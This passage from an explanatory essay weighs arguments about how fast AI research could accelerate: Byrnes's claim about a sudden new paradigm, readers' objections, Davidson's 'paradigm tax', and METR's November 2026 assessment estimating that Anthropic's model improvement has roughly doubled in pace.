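The opposing view is that any new method leaves many improvements to be found, which together are worth orders of magnitude but take many thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes traces the dispute to a comment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on an earlier essay. A tenfold gain in seven years is consistent with both views, because there could be few improvements to find, or many that are hard to find, and Byrnes's argument works only if there are few.

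Readers of the essay also questioned the tenfold figure. One objected that small-scale experiments could easily miss most of the benefit. Another compared model families on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and found that DeepMind's 2021 Gopher models reached a given score with about a tenth of the compute that two open families from 2023 needed. This might mean that DeepMind had valuable unpublished methods. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could also explain the gap. The comparison alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

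A third reader drew nearly the opposite conclusion about takeoff, that software improvements alone will probably run out after a modest effect and further progress will then require more compute. Both conclusions can be true, because the reader was considering refinements to current methods, while Byrnes was considering their replacement. The record of refinements provides no evidence on whether the paradigm Byrnes expects exists.

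If AI systems do the research, they may also at first be worse at using a new paradigm. In the Forethought essay on data, Davidson argues that today's models understand the transformer through millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code, not through the original paper. No such material would exist for a technique that an AI has just invented, so the AI might match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on its own. Davidson calls this the paradigm tax. AI systems could make up for it by generating examples of the new technique in use, which would take some time and compute. Davidson would be surprised if data problems of all kinds made an explosion take more than twice as long, but even a moderate delay would make the jump that Byrnes describes less sudden.

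### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the closest outside look so far at whether AI is already speeding up AI research. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

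The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

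METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic is therefore unlikely to be merely getting larger gains from old scale-dependent methods. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

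If one counts only public models, Mowshowitz notes, one can argue that the change was a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Adding the unreleased models makes the change look like a faster trend instead. A faster trend also means that any later jump equals fewer years of progress. If the eight-month halving time were now four months, a 77-fold gain would equal about two years of progress instead of four. This is only an illustration, because METR measured capability, not training efficiency.

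Outsiders cannot use the assessment to calculate r or to check how long the acceleration might last. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, and even those who saw the evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but the analysis behind that finding is also redacted.
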